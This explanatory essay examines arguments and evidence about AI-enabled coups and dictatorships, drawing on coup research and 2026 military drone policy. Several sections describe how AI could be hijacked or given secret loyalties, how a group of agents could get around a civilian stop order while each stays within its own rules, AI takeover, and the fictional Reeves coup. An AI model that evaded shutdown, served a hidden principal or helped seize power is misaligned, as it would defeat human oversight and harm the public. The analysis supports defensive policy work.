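# AI dictatorships and robot coups: the arguments and the evidence for each

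## What do these arguments claim, and why does taking power usually need many people?

An AI dictatorship is a state in which one person or a small group rules with the help of AI systems that do the jobs of soldiers, officials and workers. "Robot coup" is a looser term that can mean either people using armed machines to overthrow a government or machines doing so on their own. Researchers who worry about the human-led kind mostly assume that AI will obey somebody, while those who worry about machines acting on their own assume that it will not. Both groups think the outcome could be very hard to undo.

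The worry is older than current AI systems. In the 2000s the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government, a dictator or a machine. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan published "The Totalitarian Threat", an essay on what it would take for a totalitarian regime to last. Caplan thought the deaths of leaders and the example of freer countries abroad had weakened twentieth-century totalitarian regimes, and that new technology and a world government might remove both weaknesses. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then turned much of the discussion towards AI with goals of its own. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman returned to the subject of lasting regimes and asked whether advanced AI could hold a set of institutions or values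 in place almost indefinitely.

In April 2025, Finnveden, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out the human-led argument at length in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours now ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, but counts only a few dozen people working on it.

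### Coup, backsliding, takeover

A coup is an illegal and open attempt by people inside the state to remove the sitting government by force or the threat of it. An attempt can qualify even if nobody dies. This is close to the definition that the political scientists Powell and Thyne chose in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) after comparing fourteen earlier studies. The overthrow of Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 counts because Iranians carried it out, although the CIA was involved. The fall of Idi Amin in 1979 does not count because the Tanzanian army removed him. When a Thai general publicly advised the prime minister to step down in 2008, it was not a coup because the general broke no law.

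In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office seizes unlawful powers. Powell and Thyne removed 52 of these from their list, so coup statistics mostly do not cover them. In democratic backsliding, people inside the political system remove the checks on a leader step by step. This sometimes ends in an executive coup and sometimes continues without one.

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a person or small group in which AI does work that once needed many human supporters. It is not always a coup in the political scientists' sense, because those seizing power may not be part of the state apparatus. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count the heads of AI companies, who are outside the state, among the most likely culprits.

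AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity against human wishes and for their own ends. It can overlap with the human-led cases, since a plotter might rely on AI systems that only pretend to be loyal. Forethought expects such a coup might well succeed for a while, until the AI systems seized power themselves. In gradual disempowerment, unlike the other cases, people lose influence because institutions stop needing them, without anyone seizing power.

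One test of these definitions is a hypothetical leader who wins a fair election because their party has far better AI than its rivals. The AI gives the party better voter targeting, better speeches and better forecasts of which promises will hold a coalition together. In office, the leader uses a large majority to rewrite the electoral law, pack the constitutional court and lengthen the presidential term, following the constitution's procedure each time.

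This fails two requirements of Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, because nobody broke the law and nobody tried to unseat the executive. They considered a similar case from Syria, where Khaled el-Azm became premier in 1962 through a vote of confidence, dissolved parliament and began to rule by decree. They excluded these moves because the constitution allowed them, and excluded his later attempt to take powers beyond the constitution because it came from the leader himself.

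The AI-assisted leader has engaged in backsliding, not an executive coup, at least until the first unlawful act. This is probably not an AI-enabled coup either, though that is harder to judge. AI did the work of strategists and lawyers, but the voters were real people who could have voted the other way. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a scenario that also starts with landslide victories, and they call it an executive coup. In their scenario, though, the head of state also launches a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power, invokes emergency powers and finally dissolves the legislature. Backsliding becomes a coup somewhere in that sequence, most naturally at the cyberattack.

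A leader who gains power lawfully may end up with as much of it as one who breaks the law, and legality is a poor test of someone who writes the laws. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs instead ask whether AI lets a few actors severely disempower a majority of people in a way that becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. By that standard, the judgment of an elected leader depends on whether the opposition could still win the next election.

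### The people a ruler cannot do without

Every human-led scenario starts from the claim that power today depends on many people's cooperation. A president cannot personally arrest someone in the next town. Forethought notes that dictators also need soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out government action and a workforce to produce economic output. Any of these people may refuse, stall, leak or leave. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Somebody has to persuade all of them that their work is good, or at least acceptable.

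Political scientists have spent decades studying the claim that taking power usually requires persuading many people to help. In the scenarios, AI could do those people's work in the future, which would remove the need to persuade them.

The claim that taking power needs many people fits the historical record much better if it means that many people must choose not to get in the way. Taking power doesn't require many active helpers, since coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. Those battalions won where they kept the rest of the army from intervening.

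### What the coup record contains

Powell and Thyne merged fourteen existing lists into 2,141 candidate events and checked them against news archives and other historical accounts. They dropped 171 alleged coups for which they could find no evidence, 167 in which nobody openly moved to take power (mostly plots and rumours, which governments sometimes invent to justify repression), 153 that were really insurgent fighting, and several smaller groups. That left 457 attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010. Of these, 227 succeeded, meaning the plotters held power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne concede that the one-week threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it sensibly counts cases like the 1991 Soviet coup as failures, since the plotters there deposed Gorbachev for only three days.

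Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, with twelve successful coups each in 1963 and 1966, then fell, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. Africa had 169 of the attempts, the Americas 145 and Europe 12. In the decade before 2021, the world averaged about one successful coup a year, according to NoonPost. The number then rose. Powell and Thyne counted 13 attempts in Africa alone from 2021 to 2023, and Index on Censorship lists eight of them as successes, in Chad, Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Niger, Gabon and (twice) Burkina Faso. *Coups and regimes*, which uses the same dataset, reports a total of 491 attempts and 245 successes by October 2024. In August 2026, Powell and Thyne added a new attempt in Niger and announced that substantial revisions were coming.

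Almost exactly half of coup attempts succeed, but Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, explains why this doesn't mean every ambitious colonel has even odds. Plotters wait until their prospects justify the risk of execution, so the success rate reflects how much risk they will accept and is a poor measure of regime strength. This would explain why the rate has barely changed while the number of attempts has fallen sharply. If Capozza is right and AI made coups easier, there might be many more attempts without much change in the share that succeed.

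Mature democracies almost never have coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar attribute this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and who expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That expectation matters a great deal.

### Officers who watch each other

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing power* is the standard source for the idea that coups are coordination problems. It draws on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and on 300 hours of interviews with participants, many of them in Ghana. Earlier writers had treated a coup as a small battle, won by the stronger or more skilful side, or as a kind of violent election, won by the more popular side. Singh found neither account convincing. The officers in Ghana mostly said that their own politics had little to do with which side they took, and that they had wanted to be on the side that would win, for their own sake and their soldiers' sake.

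A small calculation makes the logic clearer. Suppose an officer gains 1 by backing a winning coup (a promotion, say), loses 4 by backing a losing one (prison or worse) and gets 0 by staying in barracks. Write p for the chance that the coup succeeds. Joining is then worth

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4,

which is above zero only when p is greater than 0.8. The officer joins if success looks more than 80% likely. In general the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, so harsher punishment for losers pushes it up.

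Staying in barracks may not be safe either. If the winners purge officers who stayed out, so that each of them loses 2, the officer compares 5p − 4 with −2p and joins once p passes 4/7, or about 57%. In Capozza's model, too, undecided people choose a side early when losers face a purge.

p depends on what the other officers do, and they are making the same calculation. Suppose there are a hundred officers with the 80% threshold. If they all think the coup has a 30% chance, none of them joins and it fails. If they all think it has a 90% chance, they all join and it succeeds, even though their guns and grievances are the same. Economists call this a game with multiple equilibria. The standard way to get a single prediction from it is to assume that nobody knows exactly how strong the regime is. Each person gets a slightly different impression and joins only if the regime looks weaker than some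 cutoff. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) turns this into a model that researchers can estimate from real coup attempts and their outcomes.

If beliefs decide coups, plotters should try to shape them, which is why they race to seize the radio station. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, they aim to convince the military that almost everyone in it already supports the coup and that any resistance is minor. Senior generals do this better than captains, which fits Singh's finding that coups led from the top succeed more often. The 1991 Soviet junta had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters came to doubt that their own troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

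The historian Danny Orbach accepts the general idea but disputes several of Singh's conclusions. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach (2017) objects that the sample starts only in 1950 and that seven of the eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Two of Orbach's own cases suggest that ideology matters, contrary to Singh's conclusion. In Germany in July 1944, the conspirators kept assuring colleagues that the whole army was with them, but once it was clear that Hitler had survived, nobody could believe this, because everyone knew that ordinary soldiers supported him. In Japan in 1936, a rebellion with some prospect of success collapsed after the emperor ordered the army to put it down. One could fairly reply that ideology mattered in these cases by shaping what officers expected of each other.

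The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey is a worse problem for Singh, who had given civilians and street protest very little weight. The plotters took a major television station and declared victory on air, roughly as they should have under his theory. But President Erdoğan spoke to the country through an aide's iPhone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the coup failed.

This literature interests people who worry about AI because a machine that simply follows orders isn't swayed by the prospect of promotion or prison, so it has no threshold. Suppose a coup needs 60 of 100 units. If 60 of them are machines that obey the plotter, the plotter doesn't need any officer's support. If only 30 are machines, the plotter still needs 30 human units, but every officer can see that half the necessary units are already committed, so p rises. AI could also change officers' beliefs directly. In one of Forethought's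 scenarios, most of a country's officers rely on the same AI adviser, and a handful of plotters hack it so that it tells all those officers at once that the coup has broad support.

### Coalitions and what they cost

Selectorate theory, a body of work related to the study of coups, is about what a ruler has to do to keep power. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader actually needs. The winning coalition is something like half the voters in a democracy, but may be a few hundred officers in a military regime.

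The size of a ruler's coalition determines the cheapest way to keep it happy. A ruler with 100 million dollars to spend on supporters can give 100,000 dollars to each member of a coalition of 1,000, so private favours work very well. Split among ten million people, the same money comes to ten dollars each, and the ruler does better to build roads and clinics that everyone can use. Loyalty also depends on the size of the coalition relative to the selectorate, the pool from which its members are drawn. If the 1,000 come from a selectorate of a million, a supporter who defects to a rival will probably not get a place in the rival's coalition, so supporters stay loyal.

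The evidence for the theory is contested. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the book's method for separating the effect of coalition size from the effect of democracy had biased its results, and that many of the findings did not hold up under a more standard analysis. The theory's basic logic still helps explain what the AI scenarios claim, which is that the winning coalition could shrink towards zero. Stead and Hobbs describe a ruler who no longer needs generals, intelligence chiefs or senior officials, because loyal AI systems carry out the ruler's orders directly. Selectorate theory predicts that such a ruler would spend very little on the public, though a coalition of zero is well outside anything its authors tested.

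Oil-rich states may be the closest real comparison. Governments funded by resource revenue rather than taxes on citizens often become less accountable to those citizens, which political scientists call the resource curse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that revenue from taxing AI companies could have a similar effect.

### When soldiers refuse

Mass protests show most clearly how much rulers depend on ordinary soldiers. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government or liberate a territory, and found that the nonviolent ones did better overall, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019). Chenoweth told the Belfer Center that numbers matter because they can provoke shifts in loyalty, as with the Serbian security forces in 2000, when Slobodan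 Milošević claimed to have won the election. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, likewise finds that a campaign is much more likely to succeed when large parts of the security forces side with it.

In *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) describe the earlier evidence that nonviolence causes defection as "limited and mixed", and attribute this partly to researchers grouping different kinds of disloyalty together. When they separated them, they found that nonviolent campaigns made soldiers more likely to shirk, to criticise the regime or voice support for the opposition, and to withdraw their backing. Desertion and switching sides were more common in violent campaigns. So soldiers facing a peaceful crowd typically resist quietly, by working slowly or carrying out orders with little energy. A machine built to follow orders would not resist in this way either.

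Rulers try to prevent defection among the people they rely on, but no method seems to work reliably. In research summarised by Peace Science Digest, Christoph Dworschak estimates that the likelihood of defection during a campaign is 76% in an average country whose security forces have minimal specialisation and 14% where specialisation is moderate. In Dahl's earlier work, however, defection was more common under rulers who had used a broad set of tactics to protect themselves from their own forces.

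The closest existing equivalent to a fully loyal force is one staffed with people personally tied to the ruler. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* treats such personalised forces as a stand-in for loyal ones. It argues that protesters are less likely to start a major nonviolent uprising against them, and that these forces are more likely to repress the protests that do occur. This is probably the best available evidence on what a ruler gains from singularly loyal enforcers, though it involves no AI. It supports the claim that loyalty at the top makes resistance harder, but it also means that the need for human cooperation was never as strong a check as the simplest version of the argument implies. Norad's *Pillars of protest* adds that the success rate of civil resistance has started to decline in recent years. Even so, the research on personalised forces starts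 from the fact that close supporters, not protesters, topple most dictators, so a ruler's devoted guards could still be a threat.

### Three ways AI could remove the need

One of the three risk factors Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name is singular loyalty, which means an AI system is openly built to obey one person over the law and other officials. This could arise without a plot. They imagine a military that rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first.

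Secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to advance one person's or group's interests while it seems to serve its users. People who warn about secret loyalty think the likeliest source is an executive at a frontier project (a company or state programme that builds the most capable AI systems of its time). In their scenario, the executive has AI staff build the loyalty into the next generation of systems, each generation passes it on, and eventually one of these systems runs military equipment.

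Exclusive access means that only a few people can use AI far more capable than anyone else's. They could use it to design weapons, break into other people's systems or plan a political campaign, even if the army and civil service were not already using it. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research drive rapid and accelerating progress, would make such a gap in capability more likely.

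These factors reinforce each other. A company head whose AI staff obey without question can order them to insert secret loyalties, and someone with exclusive access to the best AI can hide those loyalties from less capable auditors. All of this depends on AI that outperforms top human experts in the relevant fields. The three authors said in April 2025 that this was far beyond the systems of the day. 80,000 Hours also says power might stay spread out without special effort, for instance if there is no intelligence explosion, or if competition keeps equally good models available to many people.

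The table sets out the main scenarios with the premises that each one needs.

| Scenario | Who takes power | By what means | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup with obedient machines | A head of state or senior officer | Orders to autonomous forces | Machines replace enough soldiers, and they obey illegal orders |
| Coup by secret loyalty | Most likely the head of an AI project | Hidden loyalties in state or military systems | Someone can insert the loyalty, and testers miss it |
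| Company or project against the state | Executives or officials with exclusive access | New weapons, hacking, industrial dominance | One project gains a large lead, and the state reacts too late |
| Backsliding or executive coup | An elected leader | AI for strategy, surveillance and administration | AI weakens courts, officials and opponents faster than they adapt |
| Entrenched autocracy | A ruler already in power | AI for policing, censorship and succession | AI replaces the people who could remove the ruler |
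| AI takeover | AI systems | Deception, hacking, control of machines or people | The systems are misaligned (they pursue goals their developers did not intend), and are capable enough to win |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody in particular | Institutions come to run without people | Human work and consent lose their value, and politics does not correct for it |

The premises in the last column have very different amounts of evidence, and they can be sorted into four grades. Observed premises describe things that have happened in the world. For example, rulers depend on people who can refuse, and coups fail when officers expect them to fail. Demonstrated premises have been shown in experiments, such as the laboratory work in which researchers trained AI models to hide their goals. Inferred premises are supported by theory or history, like the argument from oil states to states that live on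 AI revenue. Assumed premises, such as an army that needs no human soldiers, are not yet directly supported.

The grades describe the kind of evidence behind each premise, not how likely the premise is to hold. An inferred premise can be more likely to hold than a demonstrated one, since a laboratory result may not carry over to a real army or ministry. Most of the scenarios also need several premises to hold at once, so strong evidence for one does not make up for having none for another.

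## Could armed machines that obey one person replace the soldiers a coup needs?

Machines could replace a plotter's soldiers only if four conditions are met. Militaries must field machines that can fight without human operators, and they must have enough of them to affect the outcome of a coup. One person must be able to command those machines, either openly or by hijacking them. The rest of the armed forces must also fail to stop them in time. Forethought worries most about a future military that uses robots and drones widely and no longer needs human soldiers to run them. No military is close to that, though several are buying drones very quickly.

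### Why a small part of the army can be enough

In May 1961, Major General Park Chung-hee took Seoul with about 3,500 soldiers, roughly 0.6% of South Korea's army of about 600,000. The prime minister hid in a convent, the president refused to order loyal troops to attack, and most of the army stayed where it was. Park only had to hold the capital while the rest of the army decided not to fight.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Tom Davidson applies Singh's account of coups as coordination problems to machines. He thinks 10% of a military's AI systems being secretly loyal to the plotter would be enough for a coup, if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

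A plotter would benefit if most of the army's machines stood down whenever two people claimed to be in charge. Yet engineers might have good reasons to design the machines to do nothing when the legal position is unclear, as a safety feature.

Automation could also help the government. Human soldiers hold back partly because they don't want to kill their own countrymen, which gives a small group of rebels time to appear to be winning. Machines that still obeyed the lawful government would attack when ordered, and might crush a small rebellion within hours. The "few battalions" claim has strong support for human armies, and it probably also holds for an army where only the plotter's share is automated. In a fully automated army, the outcome would depend much more on what the remaining machines do by default and on who can still give them orders.

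### What military machines do on their own in late 2026

Autonomy in targeting comes in degrees. The pilot of a first-person-view drone watches the picture from its camera and usually steers it all the way to the target. Some Ukrainian units use drones that let the pilot pick the target but use software to fly the last stretch, so that jamming the radio link doesn't stop the attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that identifies a target by itself and attacks it without manual human control. The primer, updated in March, describes such systems as not yet in widespread development. Some much narrower systems are decades old, such as the Phalanx guns on warships, which can fire at incoming missiles automatically.

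US policy allows lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's main rule on them, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A commander can assess the area, decide to deploy the weapon and then let it operate alone.

Most of the drones the Pentagon is ordering in bulk are simpler. According to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, the first phase of the programme asked 12 vendors for 30,000 one-way attack drones between February and July 2026, at $5,000 each. Later phases raise the order to 150,000 and lower the price to $2,300 each. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised hundreds of thousands of drones by 2027. These are targets, and deliveries may lag.

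At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in March, a senator said that this programme focuses on small first-person-view drones, while the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group handles larger attack drones. According to Inside Government Contracts, a law-firm blog, the Pentagon has requested about 54 billion dollars for the group for fiscal year 2027, up from about 226 million previously. That is roughly a 240-fold increase. Even so, a stock of 150,000 drones that each need a pilot is not a robot army, because the pilots can refuse to fly them.

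Russia has created a separate drone command with its own procurement and training. Marks, in testimony to the same Senate committee, called it a fundamentally new command structure and argued that it has let Russia wear down Ukrainian forces in ways that its conventional units could not. The command still trains human operators. Robotics Press' *U.S. Southern Command Establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* reports 9,000 Ukrainian ground-robot missions a month and a plan to buy 25,000 of the robots in the first half of 2026. The mission count doesn't show how much the robots do by themselves, and they have mainly carried supplies and wounded soldiers under remote control. China displayed robot "wolves", uncrewed ground vehicles and large underwater drones at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. A parade is poor evidence of how many machines China has or how much they can do by themselves,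 so its progress is harder to judge than Ukraine's.

Humanoid robots would matter more to a plotter than any of these, because they could in principle use the doors, vehicles and weapons that people use. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about 18 dollars an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below one dollar. But Forethought also says that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all physical tasks, and even a cheap robot is not much use as a soldier if it can't reliably search a building.

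### Crews, batteries and spare parts

A drone that chooses its own targets still needs people to charge, arm and repair it and carry it to the launch site. Independence from these workers matters as much to a plotter as autonomy in targeting, but it gets much less attention.

Suppose a plotter has 30,000 one-way drones that need no pilots, and a crew of four can prepare and launch 50 a day. Launching 5,000 a day would take 100 crews, or 400 people, and would use up the stock in six days. Four hundred is far fewer than Park's 3,500, but still a lot of people to bring into a conspiracy. But the plotter might not have to tell them, because a crew that charges batteries and loads crates may believe it is preparing for an exercise.

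The more serious problem is that a plotter who launches 5,000 attack drones a day is fighting a civil war. In most coups, soldiers guard the broadcaster, block roads and detain ministers. A one-way attack drone can kill a minister, but it can't arrest one or check papers at a roadblock. It could frighten officials into staying at home, which might be enough for a day or two. Replacing those soldiers would take capable ground robots, and there is much less evidence for those than for drones.

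Mechanics and suppliers can refuse to help, as soldiers can, but their refusal takes days or weeks to have an effect, and coups are often over within hours. The need for upkeep therefore protects a country fairly well against long rule by machines but rather badly against a quick seizure. Forethought replies that robots will eventually do the maintenance too. They may, but the Pentagon is still planning for people. The schedule for its new drone command includes instructions to the armed services on career fields for robotics.

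### Who the machines take orders from

Militaries care a great deal about who can give orders, which is one reason to doubt they would ever field a force that one person could turn against the state. US lawmakers have tried to put some of that caution into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June that sets requirements for autonomous weapons. Operators would have to be able to supervise the systems, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. The systems would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The bill would also ban the use of AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

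These rules would hinder a rogue colonel more than a president, because the president is at the top of the chain of command they protect. Manual control helps only if the person at the controls is willing to disobey. The committee would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that the weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The problem could arise without anyone intending it. Forethought points out that today's military AI follows instructions, and that human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. If the operators were removed and the design stayed the same, the AI would still obey, but nobody would be checking that its use was legal. Davidson told AXRP that it might be completely legal under current US law to program military robots to follow only the president's instructions. He thinks this would go against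 the spirit of the Constitution, which was meant to limit the president's control over the army but was written before military robots existed.

Armed machines could instead be built to refuse some orders. To prevent coups, they would have to disobey even when a commander insists that an order is legal, and Forethought expects many people to be reluctant to trust a machine with that judgment. Generals reasonably worry that a weapon that refuses lawful orders in wartime could lose a battle. A commander might also use a good AI adviser to write a legal justification that persuades the machine to obey. Suppliers can set limits on how their AI is used, but the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive action against Anthropic for keeping its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

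Control over US drones became more centralised during 2026. In April, U.S. Southern Command announced a regional command in *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). In July, the Pentagon put all its unmanned and autonomous systems under one official who reports to the deputy secretary (Seapower, 2026). On 30 September, Hegseth proposed a national Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Creating such a command requires legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

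There are ordinary military reasons to centralise drone programmes. Scattered programmes waste money and produce drones that can't work together. The Senate committee's draft also calls for a robotics command. A single headquarters is also easier for Congress to watch than dozens of small offices. But it would leave someone planning a coup with fewer people to win over and, if it led to common software, fewer systems to break into.

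### Hijacking the machines

A plotter outside the chain of command would have to take control of the machines from their owners, either by secretly programming them before delivery to obey the plotter or by hacking them afterwards.

Hacking one drone achieves very little, so in Forethought's scenario the attacker finds flaws in many systems at once, disables some and takes control of the rest. This is easier if a single AI project has designed most of the military's systems and reused the same code, because one flaw may then give access to thousands of machines. Forethought says current systems are neither autonomous enough nor common enough for hacking to produce a coup. How well AI can hack is a separate question that matters more for what a single AI company could do.

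Disabling armed machines is probably easier than commandeering them, since an attacker can jam a signal or corrupt an update without learning to direct the machine. It may also be nearly as useful to a plotter who already has a few loyal battalions and needs the other units to stay out of the way, because drones that won't start can't oppose the coup. In an army that relies heavily on drones but still has human soldiers, hacking could therefore help a plotter before any machines are worth commandeering.

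The 2021 coup in Myanmar is a useful check on this speculation. The generals seized power through an ordinary human chain of command, then controlled communications to tighten their hold on the country.

### Dividing control

Rulers have long tried to prevent coups by dividing their armed forces against each other, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing. A presidential guard, an armed police force or a militia takes orders from someone other than the army's generals, so an army that moves against the ruler may have to fight it.

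In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin used data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years to test whether rulers can protect themselves by counterbalancing, which means setting up armed units to rival the regular military. De Bruin found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance, but that regular officers' resentment of the new force can provoke the coup attempt the ruler feared. Rival armed units also give each side a reason to keep fighting, so a coup that doesn't succeed at once can grow into a civil war.

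Officers might resent being replaced by robots. If a president announced a robot guard, the generals would expect to lose influence and might attempt a coup before it arrived. If De Bruin's findings carry over, the risk of a conventional coup could rise in the years before the machines are ready.

Counterbalancing also protects the ruler, but it protects the public only sometimes. A presidential guard that answers only to the president makes a coup by the army harder but a coup by the president easier. Forethought instead wants control divided so that no one person can direct enough machines to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials or need several approvals, possibly with a judicial veto, and the military would buy its AI from more than one supplier.

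Divided control can fail in ways that checking each part separately doesn't reveal. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) worked through an example in which civilian leaders order a military AI program to stop and it starts again. Five AI agents look after the computers it runs on, handling planning, scheduling, cyber defence, user identity and continuity (restarting important programs that have stopped). None of the five can undo the stop order alone.

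Two of the agents can get around the stop order together. The scheduling agent labels the program critical and creates a spare copy, which the order doesn't cover because the copy didn't exist when the leaders issued it. The continuity agent then starts the copy. Three agents can also get around the order another way. The planning agent labels the program critical, the cyber defence agent cancels the order by flagging the civilian who gave it as suspicious, and the continuity agent restarts the original. In both cases, every agent stays within its own rules.

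Five agents can form 31 groups, counting each agent on its own as a group. Eight of these contain both the scheduling and continuity agents, and two more contain the other three conspirators without the scheduler. These 10 groups can defeat a lawful order, although reviewing each agent alone, starting from normal conditions, would reveal nothing wrong.

The civilians need a stop order that every agent must obey, stored where the agents can't change it. If they only notice the problem and repeat their order, the continuity agent can restart the program again. But a lasting stop order may also keep useful programs from restarting during an emergency.

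Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand for an invented system with fixed rules, and they ran no experiment. They do not claim to have shown that AI systems could stage a coup. They write that "political power is not stored in a data centre" and that officials, commanders and technicians would still have to decide whether to comply. Their result has a narrower use in showing how to test whether a division of control works. Dividing power helps only if no likely group of conspirators can block every means of recovery.

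Suppose a country has five commanders and several ways to shut down rogue machines, such as cutting their communications or cancelling their firing codes. Each method needs two of the commanders to act together, so that no single officer can switch off the country's defences. Either of those two can block it by refusing.

Suppose there are three means of recovery. The first needs commanders A and B, the second needs A and C, and the third needs D and E. Two conspirators are enough to block all three, even though five commanders have a part, because A can block the first two and D can block the third.

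Adding a fourth means of recovery, one that needs both B and C, raises the number of the five commanders a plotter has to recruit from two to three. The plotter now needs two of A, B and C, because if only one joins, the other two can still act. The plotter also needs D or E to block the remaining means.

This protection is easy to lose. If the machines and codes under A and D run on software from the same supplier, anyone who compromises that supplier blocks three of the four means at once and needs only B or C to block the last. Buying from two brands doesn't help if both depend on the same underlying system. Sahoo and Shenk cite older research in which separately written programs failed together far more often than they would by chance. The off switches are also a danger, because A and B could use theirs to disarm machines that were defending the government.

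All five commanders also answer to the same president, who may be able to dismiss any of them and appoint somebody more obedient. Preventing an executive coup requires giving some of the power to stop the machines to people the president can't quickly replace, such as judges or legislators. Militaries have some reason to dislike that, since an enemy attack may leave no time to reach a judge.

### Grades for the premises

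| Premise | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A small part of the army can be enough | Observed for human soldiers, inferred for machines | Past coups succeeded because other units stayed out |
| Machines fight without operators | Observed for narrow tasks, assumed for most of what soldiers do in a coup | Ship defence guns fire automatically, but coups also need arrests and roadblocks |
| Militaries field enough such machines | Assumed | Large orders exist, but many of the drones need pilots and all of them need crews |
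| One person can command them openly | Inferred | Military AI follows instructions, and chains of command end with one leader |
| One person can hijack them in large numbers | Assumed | Shared software would make it easier, but current forces offer too few autonomous machines |
| Other forces cannot stop them in time | Inferred | Armies hesitate in coups, though machines loyal to the government might not |

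## Could an AI system be made to serve one person in secret?

A plotter who can't openly command an army's machines, or hack enough of them at once, might try to make the AI that will run them secretly loyal years earlier, during its training. Researchers have made experimental models that covertly favour a country or a politician in certain situations. Nobody has publicly shown a model with a broad loyalty, which would use judgment to serve one person, hide this from inspectors and pass the loyalty on to the systems that replace it. The coup scenario needs something much closer to this broad loyalty than to what the experimental models have.

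### Backdoors and accidents

Security researchers have long studied backdoors, in which an attacker trains a model to respond to a specific trigger in a specific way. For example, a coding model might leave a security hole whenever a certain phrase appears. Kwon (2026) explains in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that an attacker creating a secret loyalty supplies only a general goal, such as advancing one person's interests, and leaves the model to work out what would serve it. To do that, the model has to know who the person is and what they want, notice an opportunity, judge the risk of getting caught and choose an action.

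A defence ministry might use AI to summarise bids for a contract. If the model has a backdoor that makes it write a glowing summary of any bid containing a planted phrase, an inspector who finds the phrase can reproduce the fault at will. If the model is instead loyal to the head of one of the bidders, the inspector has no phrase to look for. The model might play down that company's delays in one summary, leave its accident record out of the next, and summarise the bids fairly when a careful reader is likely to check.

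Many cases would fall somewhere in between. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) places them on two scales. The first is when the loyalty is active, from only after a password is given to in every conversation. The second is what the model does, from a single fixed action to anything it predicts would help the person it serves.

In accidental misalignment, the unwanted goal comes from the training process itself, so there is no culprit. A person who inserts a secret loyalty, by contrast, leaves records, can go to prison and has to get one particular goal into the model, according to *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* (2026). These facts help defenders, but a human attacker, unlike a training process, can study the auditors' methods and adapt to them.

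In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it wasn't a secret loyalty as Kwon and colleagues define it, because they reserve the term for something a person caused on purpose. But if models often favour their makers by accident, a deliberate loyalty will be easier to pass off as an accident.

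### Nathan Reeves and his witnesses

Forethought sets one version of its secret-loyalty scenario in a fictional US government project in 2030. The project's director, Nathan Reeves, replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and has them build in the loyalty. The military later deploys drones and tanks that secretly obey Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

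For the plan to work, Reeves has to insert the loyalty without any colleague noticing, and audits have to miss it. Later systems must inherit the loyalty, the army must deploy those systems, and they must act on it when he needs them. A failure at any step could stop him.

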